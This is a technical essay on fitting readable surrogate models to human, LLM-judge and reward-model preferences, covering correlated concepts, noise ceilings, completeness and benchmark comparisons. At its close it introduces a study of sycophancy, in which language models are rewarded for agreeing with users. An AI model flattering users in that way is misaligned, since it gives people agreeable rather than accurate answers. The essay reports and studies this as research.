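The formula follows from treating the two scores as a random point's positions along two directions in a plane, with an angle of arccos(*r*) between them. Each score changes sign at a line through the centre, and the two lines cross at the same angle. The scores have opposite signs only if the point falls in one of the two wedges with that angle, which together take up arccos(*r*)/π of the plane. With *r* = 0.9, the angle is 25.8 degrees out of 180, so the scores disagree on 14.4% of pairs and agree on 85.6%.

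If a surrogate weights both concepts equally, its total has a correlation with expertise of

$$\frac{1+0.9}{\sqrt{2+2(0.9)}} = 0.975$$

which gives 92.8% agreement. A surrogate predicts correctly when it agrees with expertise and the person follows expertise, or when it disagrees and the person does too. Its accuracy is therefore 0.66*a* + 0.34(1 − *a*).

| What the surrogate uses | Agreement with expertise | Accuracy |
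|---|---|---|
| Expertise only | 100% | 66.0% |
| Both equally | 92.8% | 63.7% |
| Confidence only | 85.6% | 61.4% |

The last surrogate is based on entirely the wrong reason, but its accuracy is only 4.6 points lower. The surrogate that assigns half the credit to an irrelevant concept loses 2.3 points. On a test of 400 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 66% is √(0.66 × 0.34 / 400), or about 2.4 points, so the 2.3-point loss is within sampling error.

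Averaging over many random splits, as Calderon and colleagues did, reduces the standard error, but not much below 0.8 points, because all their splits came from the same 3,200 comparisons. Comparing two surrogates on the same pairs also reduces the error, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. The expertise and equal-weight surrogates disagree on about 29 pairs in 400, which gives a standard error of 1.3 points for the difference. A test would still often miss a true gap of 2.3 points.

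The example also makes the surrogates easier to tell apart by assuming that the person errs equally often on easy and close pairs. Under the logistic model, people err most on close pairs, which is where these surrogates tend to disagree. If the noise is a normally distributed error added to the expertise score, and the expertise surrogate still gets 66.0%, the equal-weight surrogate gets 65.6% and the confidence surrogate gets 64.3%. The gap between the expertise and equal-weight surrogates is now 0.4 points, and researchers would need roughly 15,000 shared test pairs for it to reach two standard errors.

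Regression weights aren't chosen to maximise accuracy, and with enough data a regression would usually give expertise more weight than confidence here. But the correlation between the two makes the standard error of each weight about 2.3 times what it would be if they were unrelated. And if expertise is missing from the list of concepts, more data won't help, because the surrogate will put the weight on confidence and still predict well above chance.

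### Linear models of human judges

A model can reproduce a person's judgements without following the steps that person took to reach them. Psychologists faced this problem when they fitted linear models to the judgements of experts, such as clinicians who diagnosed patients from test scores, and read the weights as a description of how the experts used the information. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, one of the founding papers, Hoffman (1960) borrowed the term "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. Hoffman described the mental steps clinicians take as complex and different for each person, yet still open to rigorous study.

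Later work on a well-known set of judgements bears him out. The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected judgements of mental disorder that clinicians made from patients' profiles on a personality questionnaire. Earlier researchers had failed to find non-linear patterns in such judgements. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reports that models that include the scatter of scores within a profile fit Meehl's data better than the linear model, and attributes the earlier failures to a lack of good non-linear models.

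Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, studied models with unoptimised weights, including models that weight every predictor equally, and found that equal weights were "quite robust" for predicting numerical outcomes and did better than clinical intuition. Cook (2013), in *Robustness of equal weights*, quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's summary that an equal-weight formula is likely to predict new cases about as accurately as the regression that was optimal on the original sample.

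A surrogate can predict a person's choices well even when its weights are wrong, so predictive accuracy doesn't show that the weights can be trusted as an explanation. For example, if five concepts each have a correlation of 0.6 with every other, and a person's true weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the agreement formula implies that a surrogate with five equal weights would favour the same response as the true weights on 95% of pairs. A surrogate with the weights reversed, 1 to 5, would rank the reasons in exactly the wrong order but still agree on 90%. If the person chooses the response favoured by their true weights 66% of the time, the equal-weight surrogate would predict 64.4% of their choices correctly and the reversed one 62.7%.

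Dawes was predicting outcomes such as students' grades, not explaining people's choices, so his result doesn't show that any particular surrogate is wrong. But it does mean that when concepts overlap, as expertise, authority and depth of knowledge very probably do, a surrogate's accurate predictions are only weak evidence that its weights are in the right order.

### Many accurate models, different reasons

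Many models can have about the same error but give different accounts of which variables matter. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses tell different stories about the same incident. In his example of choosing the best five variables out of 30, there are about 140,000 possible sets, and many of them typically come within 1% of the lowest error. The 75 shared concepts in Calderon and colleagues' study would give about 17 million sets of five.

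The choice among these models can depend on trivial details. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of his training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that researchers therefore could not determine which model had generated the data.

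Refitting a surrogate on many resampled versions of the data shows which of its reasons are fragile. Murdoch and colleagues advise against interpreting a sparse set of coefficients if small changes to the data alter it. Averaging many models can also help, and Breiman cites a study of toxic chemicals in which it improved both accuracy and stability. The drawback is a longer list of variables. Neither approach corrects an omission that all the models share. For example, a hundred surrogates could all attribute preferences to confidence because expertise was not among their variables.

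Even unlimited data sometimes can't show which rewards explain people's preferences. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* for a common model, in which people comparing two short stretches of behaviour prefer the one with the higher total reward. Suppose a person loses one point for every step towards a goal. If the two stretches are equally long, changing this loss to a gain of one point adds the same amount to both totals, so every predicted preference stays the same. Both versions are therefore equally accurate, even though the person should hurry to the goal under the first and never arrive under the second.

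### Simplicity, coverage and fit

A surrogate has to be simple enough to read, and that simplicity can make it less accurate. Breiman compared single decision trees, which are easy to follow, with random forests, which combine the votes of many trees and are very hard to follow. The forest cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter-recognition dataset, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes dataset. The accuracy lost by using a readable model therefore varies a great deal, and researchers can only find out how much they are losing by fitting an unreadable model to the same data.

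Narrowing the range of cases a surrogate has to describe can recover some of the fit. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, call this range the surrogate's coverage. They trained a neural network to separate two crescents of points, chose one point, and fitted logistic regressions to the network's outputs within circles of different sizes around it. Shrinking the largest circle improved the fit but also changed the weight on the first feature from positive to negative. Each weight was correct for its own region, but anyone who used the regression from the largest circle to understand the network's decision near the chosen point would have got the direction of that feature's effect wrong.

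Preferences could easily behave this way. If people like jokes in casual conversation and dislike them in legal advice, a single weight for humour may come out near zero and describe neither setting. Calderon and colleagues' domain weights partly address this problem, but domains are still broad. "Legal advice", for example, covers both parking fines and custody disputes.

Narrowing the range a surrogate covers is easy when the target is a model, because researchers can collect as many new decisions from it as they need. Poyiadzi and colleagues sampled 2,000 points for most of their circles. When researchers have only a file of past human choices, a narrower range leaves them with less data. Splitting a domain's 400 comparisons evenly into ten topics would leave 40 for each, and even if a researcher used all 40 for testing, the standard error of the accuracy would be about 7.5 percentage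 points.

### Matching a model or matching people

A surrogate for a reward model can accurately predict the reward model's choices, which is usually called fidelity, or the choices of the people whose judgements trained the reward model. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows how much the two kinds of accuracy can differ. Eshbaugh trained neural networks to predict numbers, fitted a linear surrogate to each network's predictions, and compared it with a linear model fitted directly to the data.

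On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in the actual costs, the direct linear model for 78%, and the surrogate for 67%. The network's advantage over the direct linear model was only nine percentage points, so the 8% of variation in its predictions that the surrogate didn't account for could easily include what made the network more accurate.

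The surrogate predicted costs less accurately than the linear model fitted directly to them. If a network predicted the average cost for every kind of patient perfectly, the best linear approximation to the network would also be the best linear model of the costs. The surrogate's lower accuracy must therefore come from errors it copied from the network, from the fitting procedure or from a limited sample. This result comes from one small dataset, and the size of the gap may not generalise.

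Eshbaugh's second real dataset, on Californian house prices, shows that the same fidelity can mean different things in practice. He trained the models on districts in the middle 80% of incomes and tested them on the extremes. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle range and the richest tenth. The surrogate predicted prices considerably worse than the network in the middle range, but better than the network in the richest tenth.

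How often a surrogate matches a reward model does not by itself determine how often it matches people. Suppose a surrogate matches a reward model's preference judgements on 90% of pairs, and the reward model matches people's on 75%. The surrogate's accuracy on people could then be anywhere from 65%, if it departs from the reward model only where the reward model is right about people, to 85%, if it departs only where the reward model is wrong. If its departures are unrelated to the reward model's errors, its accuracy is 70%.

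An explanation can be wrong about people even when the surrogate predicts accurately. If people slightly prefer longer answers but a reward model strongly favors them, a surrogate with a large weight on length would describe the reward model correctly but overstate how much people care about length. A developer looking for faults in the reward model needs this explanation, but a researcher would be wrong to present it as a finding about human preferences.

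The remedy is to test the surrogate on the human choices as well, and preferably to fit a second surrogate directly to those choices and compare the two sets of weights. In *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023) propose separate measures for a surrogate's fidelity, its loss of performance relative to the original model, and the stability of the features it uses. Reporting these separately would prevent a high fidelity score from being treated as evidence of the other two properties. None of the three measures would detect a concept score that merely restates the verdict, since such a score raises accuracy without giving a reason for the verdict.

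### Using log loss to compare rival accounts

Accuracy records only which response a surrogate favours, so it discards the useful information in the surrogate's probabilities. Log loss includes that information. It is the penalty developers use to train reward models, averaged over all choices. Lower is better, and guessing 50% every time gives 0.693.

The person in the earlier example picks the clearer but less expert response 57% of the time. A surrogate that gives this response a 57% chance and one that gives it an 80% chance both predict the same winner, so both have an accuracy of 57%. Their log losses are 0.683 and 0.819, respectively. The second surrogate greatly overstates how much clarity outweighs expertise, an error that affects its log loss but not its accuracy.

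Knox and colleagues used log loss to compare two accounts of what people prefer. They taught people a game in which a van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and pays for each move. The players then compared pairs of short routes. After excluding players who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

On the usual account, known as partial return, people prefer the route that earns more money while they watch. On the rival account, people prefer the route with less regret, meaning the one that falls less far short of the best possible play:

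$$\text{regret}=V_{\text{start}}-(\text{earnings}+V_{\text{end}})$$

Here *V* is the most the van could still earn from a given position. Suppose it starts at a position worth $40 and makes two moves that cost $1 each. If it heads towards the destination and reaches a position worth $42, its regret is 40 − (−2 + 42) = 0. If it heads away and reaches a position worth $38, its regret is 4. Both routes earn −$2, so they are equal by partial return, but the first is better by regret.

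| Account of the preferences | Log loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Fitted weights on all three parts of regret | 0.548 | 58% |

The last column is the geometric mean, *e* raised to minus the loss. Over 1,812 choices, the small differences in loss add up to a total log loss about 85 lower under regret than under partial return. That would be overwhelming evidence for regret if the choices were independent. They are not fully independent, because each person made dozens of them, but the ranking of the two accounts is still unlikely to be due to chance.

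The bottom row shows that regret is not fully accurate either. For that model, the researchers fitted separate weights for the starting position, the earnings and the final position. Regret requires weights of −1, 1 and 1, and partial return requires 0, 1 and 0. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, were −0.53, 1.0 and 0.94. People apparently did consider where the van started, but only about half as much as regret requires. Comparing log loss had identified the better of the two accounts, and the more flexible model then showed where that account was wrong.

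Knox and colleagues dropped 93 of their 143 participants, 58 after a comprehension test and 35 for preferring a route that hit a sheep. This may have helped the regret account somewhat, because it assumes that people can recognise good play. The study's design was a more important advantage. The researchers knew the value of every position and deliberately chose many pairs on which the two accounts made opposite predictions. Pairs in a file of Reddit votes are not selected this way. In the earlier example, expertise and confidence favour different responses in only 14% of pairs, so nearly all the evidence about which one matters has to come from those pairs.

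## How much of a preference judgement can be predicted

A surrogate that predicts 66% of people's choices may have captured nearly everything predictable about them, or less than half of it. Which is true depends on how much people agree with one another and how consistent each person's own choices are, because no model can reliably predict a choice that could have gone either way. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) compares two forecasts with 55% accuracy. That accuracy is strikingly good for predicting a share price's movement from past returns, but extremely weak for predicting the Earth's movement from the positions and masses of the Sun and planets.

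### How often people agree

Most preference datasets contain one judgement per pair, so researchers have to collect more to measure how much people disagree. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, had professional annotators judge 1,400 conversations from Anthropic's public dataset, half for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Three annotators judged each conversation and could choose either response or stay neutral. Individual labels matched the majority label 76.7% of the time for helpfulness and 79.8% for harmlessness.

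These figures are too high to serve as noise ceilings, because each person's own vote helps to form the majority. If three people chose among the three labels at random, 3 of the 27 equally likely outcomes would be unanimous, 18 would be two against one, and 6 would have no majority. If we leave out those 6, as He and colleagues did with conversations that had no majority, even these random voters would match the majority 71% of the time.

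How often two annotators agree is a better guide. Every pair agrees in a unanimous conversation, but only one pair in three agrees in a two-to-one split. Overall, the agreement rate is twice the match rate minus one, which is about 53% for helpfulness and 60% for harmlessness, compared with 43% for random labels.

Some of this disagreement may be mild, with one person neutral and the other slightly in favour of a response. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), annotators compared research ideas and could call a tie. Two annotators gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they picked opposite sides only 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, only one of them called a tie. Measured agreement therefore depends on how researchers treat ties. It is 44% if ties count as verdicts, and at most 81% (44 out of 54) if researchers count only the cases where both annotators picked a side.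 The second figure would be lower if some of the matching verdicts were ties.

Agreement can also be low when people have to choose. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 participants who had passed attention checks judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Two participants agreed 56.0% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

People also disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. An LLM had written one answer in each pair with access to personal facts about the participant. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called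 it "slightly better".

The sample is small, so the standard error is at least 5 percentage points, and a participant who switched to "about the same" apparently counted as disagreeing. But the researchers had used an LLM to select pairs with substantial differences, so participants weren't comparing near-identical answers.

### From agreement to a ceiling

The rate at which two people agree puts limits on the noise ceiling. Suppose a share *p* of people prefers the more popular response in a pair. The best possible prediction is that response, which is right with probability *p*. Two random people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², because they can both choose the popular response or both choose the other one.

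It is easier to work with the popular response's lead, *d* = 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. The best accuracy on the pair is then (1 + *d*)/2, and the agreement is (1 + *d*²)/2. Averaging over all pairs gives the ceiling *C* and the agreement rate *A*:

$$C=\frac{1+\mathbb{E}[d]}{2},\qquad A=\frac{1+\mathbb{E}[d^2]}{2}$$

Since *d* lies between 0 and 1, *d*² is never larger than *d*, so *C* is at least *A*. And since the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, 𝔼[*d*] is at most √𝔼[*d*²], which equals √(2*A* − 1). Therefore

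$$A\;\le\;C\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

If two people agree 70% of the time, a model can predict one person's choice at most (1 + √0.4)/2, or about 82%, of the time. This limit applies if every pair splits people 82 to 18. The limit falls to 70% if people are unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly split on the other 60%, because a model can only guess on the evenly split pairs. Collecting more than two judgements per pair narrows this range by showing whether the disagreement is spread across pairs or concentrated in some of them.

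The formula assumes two options and a model that doesn't know who is choosing. If half of all people always want the shorter response and half always want the longer one, two random people agree 50% of the time, so the ceiling is 50%. A model that knows each person's taste could still predict every choice. The limit for a personalised model depends on how consistent each person is. The 68% repeat rate would put that limit between 68% and 80%, if the two sessions were independent and ties didn't matter. If participants remembered their first choices, this estimate would be too high. He and colleagues say that a delayed retest of their annotators would have given such a ceiling, but they did not run one.

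The ceiling also depends on whether the model predicts individual votes or the majority's choice. With the 56% agreement on persuasive arguments, no model that ignores who is voting can predict individual votes more than 67% of the time. An LLM judge in the same work matched the majority on 72.0% of pairs, which is possible because the majority's choice varies less than an individual's. On average, 65.2% of the voters on a pair sided with the majority. If the judge's errors were unrelated to how close the vote was, it would predict an individual's vote only about 57% of the time (0.72 × 0.652 + 0.28 × 0.348). The figure would be somewhat higher if it erred mostly on close votes.

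In the data for Calderon and colleagues' surrogate, most of the "human" labels come from clear wins in upvotes, which are closer to a majority's judgement than to one person's. The ceiling on prediction accuracy for their data could therefore be well above what agreement between two individual readers would suggest. The actual ceiling is unknown because nobody can rerun a Reddit thread with new voters.

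### Completeness

Fudenberg and colleagues' measure, completeness, is the share of the achievable improvement over a baseline that a model attains. They developed it in a working paper that became a 2022 journal article. With *E* for the expected error,

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{E_{\text{baseline}}-E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{baseline}}-E_{\text{best}}}$$

If a surrogate has 66% accuracy, the ceiling is 75% and the baseline is chance, the errors are 50% for the baseline, 34% for the surrogate and 25% for the best possible model. Completeness is then (50 − 34)/(50 − 25) = 64%, which means the surrogate achieves 64% of the possible reduction in error over the baseline.

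The same 66% can mean very different things depending on agreement:

| Two people agree | Ceiling | Completeness of a 66% surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 56–67% | 92–100% |
| 60% | 60–72% | 72–100% |
| 70% | 70–82% | 51–80% |
| 80% | 80–89% | 41–53% |
| 90% | 90–95% | 36–40% |

In the top two rows, the surrogate's own accuracy rules out any ceiling below 66%, which is why completeness stops at 100%.

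*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* allows a rough calculation on real data. The researchers trained a readable logistic model and tested it on people whose choices were not in the training data, using only the 291 "much better" preferences. It predicted 72.8% of them. The repeat rate for such preferences was 73.9%, which implies a ceiling between 74% and 85% and a completeness between 66% and 95%. This range is wide and rests on 46 repeated judgements, but it suggests that the model had captured most of what was predictable. The 72.8% is not comparable with Calderon and colleagues' 65.5%, because keeping only strong preferences raises the ceiling.

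Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the lowest possible error with a method they call Table Lookup. For each combination of inputs, it predicts whatever minimises the error on past cases with exactly that combination. In two of their applications, a leading model of how people value gambles was 95% complete by this measure, while the best model they used of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete.

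The method needs many observations of each combination, which preference datasets rarely provide, but it could work for a very small surrogate. Two concepts with three possible scores each give nine combinations, so 3,200 comparisons would provide an average of about 356 per combination. If Table Lookup predicted much better than the logistic model, the weighted sum would be the wrong formula for those two concepts.

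But completeness measured this way depends on which inputs the surrogate uses. A surrogate that uses only clarity and confidence could be 100% complete on those two scores and still miss expertise. For an explanation, the relevant limit is how well any model could predict judgements from the full text of both responses. Estimating that limit requires repeated judgements of the same pairs.

### The same surrogate with different targets

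Calderon and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression, with the same concept scores, to the preferences of people, LLM judges and reward models. Accuracy was 65.5% for people, between 78.2% and 85.0% for the nine LLM judges, and 69.6% and 69.7% for the two reward models.

The reward models are the easiest case to interpret because a reward model gives a response the same score every time, so its choices contain no noise and the ceiling is 100%. The whole 30-point shortfall therefore comes from the surrogate. It may lack concepts, score them inaccurately, have too little training data, or use a weighted sum that can't represent how the reward model combines them. Its completeness is only about 39%. For people, 65.5% accuracy could mean a completeness of 31% if their choices were perfectly predictable, or 100% if the ceiling were 65.5%. The surrogate may therefore explain people better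 than it explains the reward models, even though it predicts people's choices less accurately.

Surrogates predict LLM judges better than they predict people partly because of which pairs the researchers kept, and not only because judges may follow simpler rules. The researchers showed each judge every pair twice, once in each order, and fitted the surrogate only to pairs on which the judge's answer stayed the same. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer on 21.3% of pairs with no worked examples in the prompt and on 10.7% with ten. The surrogate predicted 82.8% of the remaining choices without examples and 78.2% with ten. If it were right on half of the removed pairs, those figures would fall to 75.8% and 75.2%, and the gap between them would shrink from 4.6 points to 0.6. Both would still be about six points above the figures for reward models, whose close calls stayed in the data because a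 reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score.

The concept scores may account for some of the remaining six points. Gemini 1.5 Pro assigned them, and the two targets that the surrogate predicted best, at 84.1% and 85.0%, were both versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. A surrogate that uses Gemini's scores for concepts such as clarity has an advantage in predicting Gemini's preferences.

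The surrogate is at a disadvantage when predicting people because it relies on Gemini's concept scores, and people may score the concepts differently. Calderon and colleagues had six people score 40 pairs on ten concepts each and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The average kappa between any two people was 0.27, and the kappa between Gemini and the human majority was 0.33. The researchers wanted to show that Gemini scores about as well as a typical person, and the result supported this. But if a voter would score clarity differently from Gemini, the surrogate will mispredict that voter even if they chose consistently on clarity. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these errors from noise.

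Repeated judgements are also needed when the target is an LLM judge, and they are easy to collect. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3, the most consistent judge tested on the chat evaluation MT-Bench, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. On average, two runs therefore agreed at most about 74% of the time. To account for this, a researcher can run the judge many times and fit the surrogate to its most common verdict.

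A single set of human choices can be enough to prove that a surrogate has missed something, but not to measure how much. When Calderon and colleagues switched from comparing responses on each concept to rating them separately, accuracy on legal advice rose from 62.3% to 71.2%, while accuracy on software questions fell from 70.8% to 63.8%. Both methods predicted the same choices, so the ceiling for legal advice must be around 71% or higher, and about nine points of the first surrogate's shortfall there were due to poor fit. The two methods' overall averages, 65.5% and 66.0%, are too close to show these differences. A better model might raise the known minimum, but without repeated judgements we can't tell how far the ceiling is above it.

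Repeated judgements also let researchers check whether a model's errors fall where people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares models' scores with human preference ratings on 500 pairs of responses. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation fell from 0.43 on all the pairs to 0.26 on the 60% with the most disagreement. Some of that drop is probably automatic, because average human ratings are closer together when people disagree, which leaves less variation to predict. A surrogate that erred just as often on nearly unanimous pairs would have a much more serious problem, because noise in the human judgements couldn't explain those errors.

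### Training on a reward model's choices

Sodhi and colleagues found that ARGO rubrics scored about 76% when trained on a reward model's labels and about 64% when trained on users' raw choices. This gap looks like a direct measurement of how much noise in human choices limits prediction.

The gap is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't make clear how the rubrics were scored. In its main results, accuracy means agreement with the reward model. If the same is true here, rubrics trained on the reward model had an advantage because they were tested on the target they had learned from, and the 64% doesn't measure how well anything predicts people's judgements.

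If they instead scored each set of rubrics against the kind of labels it was trained on, noise in the users' choices could alone produce the whole gap. A rubric that matched a noise-free target 76% of the time would match users 64% of the time if the users followed that target in 77% of their choices (0.76 × 0.77 + 0.24 × 0.23). The most interesting possibility is that they scored both sets against the users' choices, because the reward model would then have helped a readable surrogate predict those choices 12 percentage points better than training on the users' own labels did. Publishing both sets' accuracy on the same held-out user choices would show whether the reward model gave that improvement.

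## Surrogates against LLM judges, reward models and fine-tuned LLMs

Even without repeated judgements, researchers can look for patterns that a surrogate has missed by running black-box models on the same choices.

Calderon and colleagues compared their surrogate with 24 competing models, and it roughly tied with the best of them. That is a respectable result for a weighted sum, but it depends heavily on the kind of choices in the test, and the competing models date from 2024 or earlier.

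### The contest in eight domains

The surrogate's accuracies, reported earlier, are averages over 25 random splits of the 3,200 comparisons into 2,800 for training and 400 for testing. The researchers used only five splits for the fine-tuned language models. An LLM judge earned half a point if its answer changed with the order of the responses, the same as a random guess would earn on average.

| Predictor | Labelled pairs it learned from | Accuracy on human choices |
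|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, rating method | 2,800 | 66.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, eight votes with ten examples each | up to 80 | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with LoRA | up to 2,800 | 65.8% |
| Surrogate, comparison method | 2,800 | 65.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, no examples | none | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | none | 64.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no examples | none | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | none | 62.8% |
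| Four fine-tuned encoders | up to 2,800 | 59.1–61.2% |
| Skywork (reward model) | none | 58.3% |
| QRM (reward model) | none | 57.7% |

Encoders are smaller language models that read text without generating any. QRM and Skywork were the two top-ranked reward models of their size on a public leaderboard when the researchers chose them.

In one place Calderon and colleagues write that their model "outperforms all alternatives", and in another that its accuracy is "comparable to the strongest baseline". Only the second statement fits their figures. The rating version ties with the eight-vote judge, and the comparison version comes in slightly behind both that judge and the fine-tuned Llama. (The Llama figure is itself a little uncertain, because the eight domain accuracies printed for it average 65.6%, not 65.8%.)

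Accuracy fell when the judges were asked to reason step by step before giving a verdict. All six LLMs tested without examples lost between 0.2 and 1.9 points, and the eight-vote judge with ten examples dropped from 66.0% to 63.6%. Written reasoning gives people something to read, but in this comparison the judges that produced it were slightly worse at predicting what people chose.

### How small a gap the contest could detect

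Calderon and colleagues print these accuracies without confidence intervals, but it is possible to estimate how much luck could move them. As in the earlier comparison of two surrogates, only the pairs on which the models disagree affect the gap. If they disagree on a share *q* of *n* test pairs and their accuracies are close, the standard error of the gap is about

$$\text{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}$$

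Two models that are each 65% accurate, with unrelated errors, would disagree on 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 45.5% of pairs. Real models tend to make some of the same mistakes, so *q* is plausibly between 30% and 45%. If both models had been tested on all 3,200 pairs, the standard error would be between 1.0 and 1.2 points. A gap of less than about 2 points could easily be due to chance.

For the fine-tuned models, each pair has a one in eight chance of being in a given test set, so five random test sets cover only 1 − (7/8)⁵, or 49%, of the pairs. This raises the standard error of a gap to roughly 1.5 to 1.8 points, not counting randomness in training.

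By this standard, the surrogate's lead is real over the encoders (at least 4.3 points) and the reward models (at least 7.2 points), but borderline over GPT-4o (1.5 to 2.0 points). The data are insufficient to rank the top four rows of the table. Detecting a true half-point difference between two models would take about 56,000 test pairs if the models disagree on 35% of them.

The tie is also too imprecise to rule out that the black-box model is better. The surrogate's accuracy is about 16 points above chance, so a black-box model that was really 2 points more accurate would improve on chance by an eighth more, and the comparison would probably have missed that difference.

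### Who had seen the answers

The surrogate and the fine-tuned models learned from thousands of choices in the same eight domains, and the eight-vote judge had examples in its prompts. GPT-4o without examples and the reward models relied on general knowledge to predict what Reddit voters like. Some of the surrogate's lead over these two comes from its training on data from those domains.

The surrogate also used labels at two stages. It was trained on 2,800 labelled pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was given another 3,200 when it proposed the concepts, although it may have made little use of which response won. The eight-vote judge reached the same accuracy using at most 80 labelled pairs for any one prediction. That is a strong argument for the judge for someone who has few labels and only wants predictions.

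The contribution of the 80 examples is less clear. Gemini 1.5 Flash gained 1.4 points over its score without examples, but the researchers added the examples and the voting together, so either could be responsible.

The most informative comparison for a concept surrogate is with the LLM that scores its concepts. If that LLM predicts people's preferences just as well when asked directly which response is better, the concepts and weights add nothing to prediction. Here the scorer, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got 64.0% when asked directly, and the surrogate added 1.5 to 2.0 points using 2,800 labels. Calderon and colleagues never gave Gemini 1.5 Pro examples when they tested it as a judge, because of the cost. If examples had added the same 1.4 points as they did for the smaller Gemini model, it would have reached 65.4%, reducing the surrogate's advantage to between 0.1 and 0.6 points.

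Testing the surrogate on a new domain makes the comparison with untrained judges fairer, because then neither has learned from that domain's votes. With one domain left out of training at a time, the surrogate got 62.9% by the comparison method and 63.3% by the rating method. That puts it slightly below GPT-4o and both Gemini models without examples, where before it was slightly above them. (It still had one small advantage, since the shared concepts could include some that Gemini had found in the left-out domain.)

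The average for new domains also hides a poor result on PKU, a safety dataset. After training on the other seven domains, the rating version correctly predicted which answers to risky questions people would prefer only 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance. The comparison version reached 60.5%.

### Votes, GPT-4's verdicts and direct comparisons

Six of the eight domains consist of votes, but UltraFeedback consists of GPT-4's verdicts, so accuracy on it measures agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people. Without UltraFeedback, the averages change only modestly, to 64.6% and 65.3% for the two surrogates, 65.4% for the eight-vote judge, 65.8% for the fine-tuned Llama and 62.6% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's average falls the most, which is unsurprising because on UltraFeedback it was predicting its predecessor's verdicts.

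PKU is the only domain in which people directly compared AI responses, as the workers and chatbot users do when they make the judgements that developers train on. The contest's results differ quite a bit from the overall average when they are split by the source of the labels.

| Predictor | Six domains of votes | UltraFeedback (GPT-4's labels) | PKU (people compared AI responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
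| Surrogate, rating method | 66.5% | 71.3% | 58.1% |
| Surrogate, comparison method | 65.2% | 71.6% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, eight votes | 65.8% | 70.1% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 66.7% | 64.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 62.3% | 73.9% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 61.7% | 71.3% | 67.5% |
| QRM | 54.3% | 71.3% | 64.0% |
| Skywork | 55.5% | 73.5% | 60.1% |

When predicting votes, the surrogate beats GPT-4o by 3 to 4 points and the reward models by about 10 points or more. That advantage disappears on UltraFeedback and PKU. The reward models do very poorly in the overall ranking because six of the eight domains consist of replies that people wrote for a forum, which these models were not built to judge. QRM scored 49.0% on travel questions, which is worse than guessing, but it beat both versions of the surrogate on PKU.

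Requiring both replies to be of similar length may have further hurt the reward models' performance, because a model that had learned to favour long answers could not use length to choose between them. Matching lengths is a sensible way to get cleaner explanations, but it removes a cue that is available in many other datasets.

The PKU results should concern anyone who wants to use this surrogate to explain judgements of chatbots. GPT-4o with reasoning beat the comparison version by 6.5 points and the rating version by 9.4. With 400 pairs, the standard error of such a gap is around 3 points, and picking the best of 24 rivals after the fact exaggerates the gap, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, at least one black-box model seems to have picked up a pattern that the surrogate missed in the domain most like the data that RLHF uses.

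The overall ranking also depends on the mix of domains. If the three kinds of label counted equally, GPT-4o without examples would come first in this table with 66.9%, ahead of the surrogates' 65.9% and 65.3%. There is no principled reason to prefer that weighting to the original one, but the ranking changes so easily that it is weak evidence of which method is better.

Accuracy also differs widely within the voting domains. The fine-tuned Llama predicted 72.7% of choices on legal advice and 69.2% on food, while the comparison version of the surrogate predicted 62.3% and 61.2%. On general questions, the fine-tuned Llama predicted only 55.0%, down from 62.9% before fine-tuning. Models with nearly identical averages therefore get different pairs right.

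### A surrogate against a 52-billion-parameter reward model

The best-known comparison on AI responses is in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built a surrogate to test whether people reward responses that agree with them. Claude 2 generated possible features, and the researchers merged the duplicates to get 24, such as "truthful", "polite" and "matches human style". GPT-4 then compared the two responses on every feature in each of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons.

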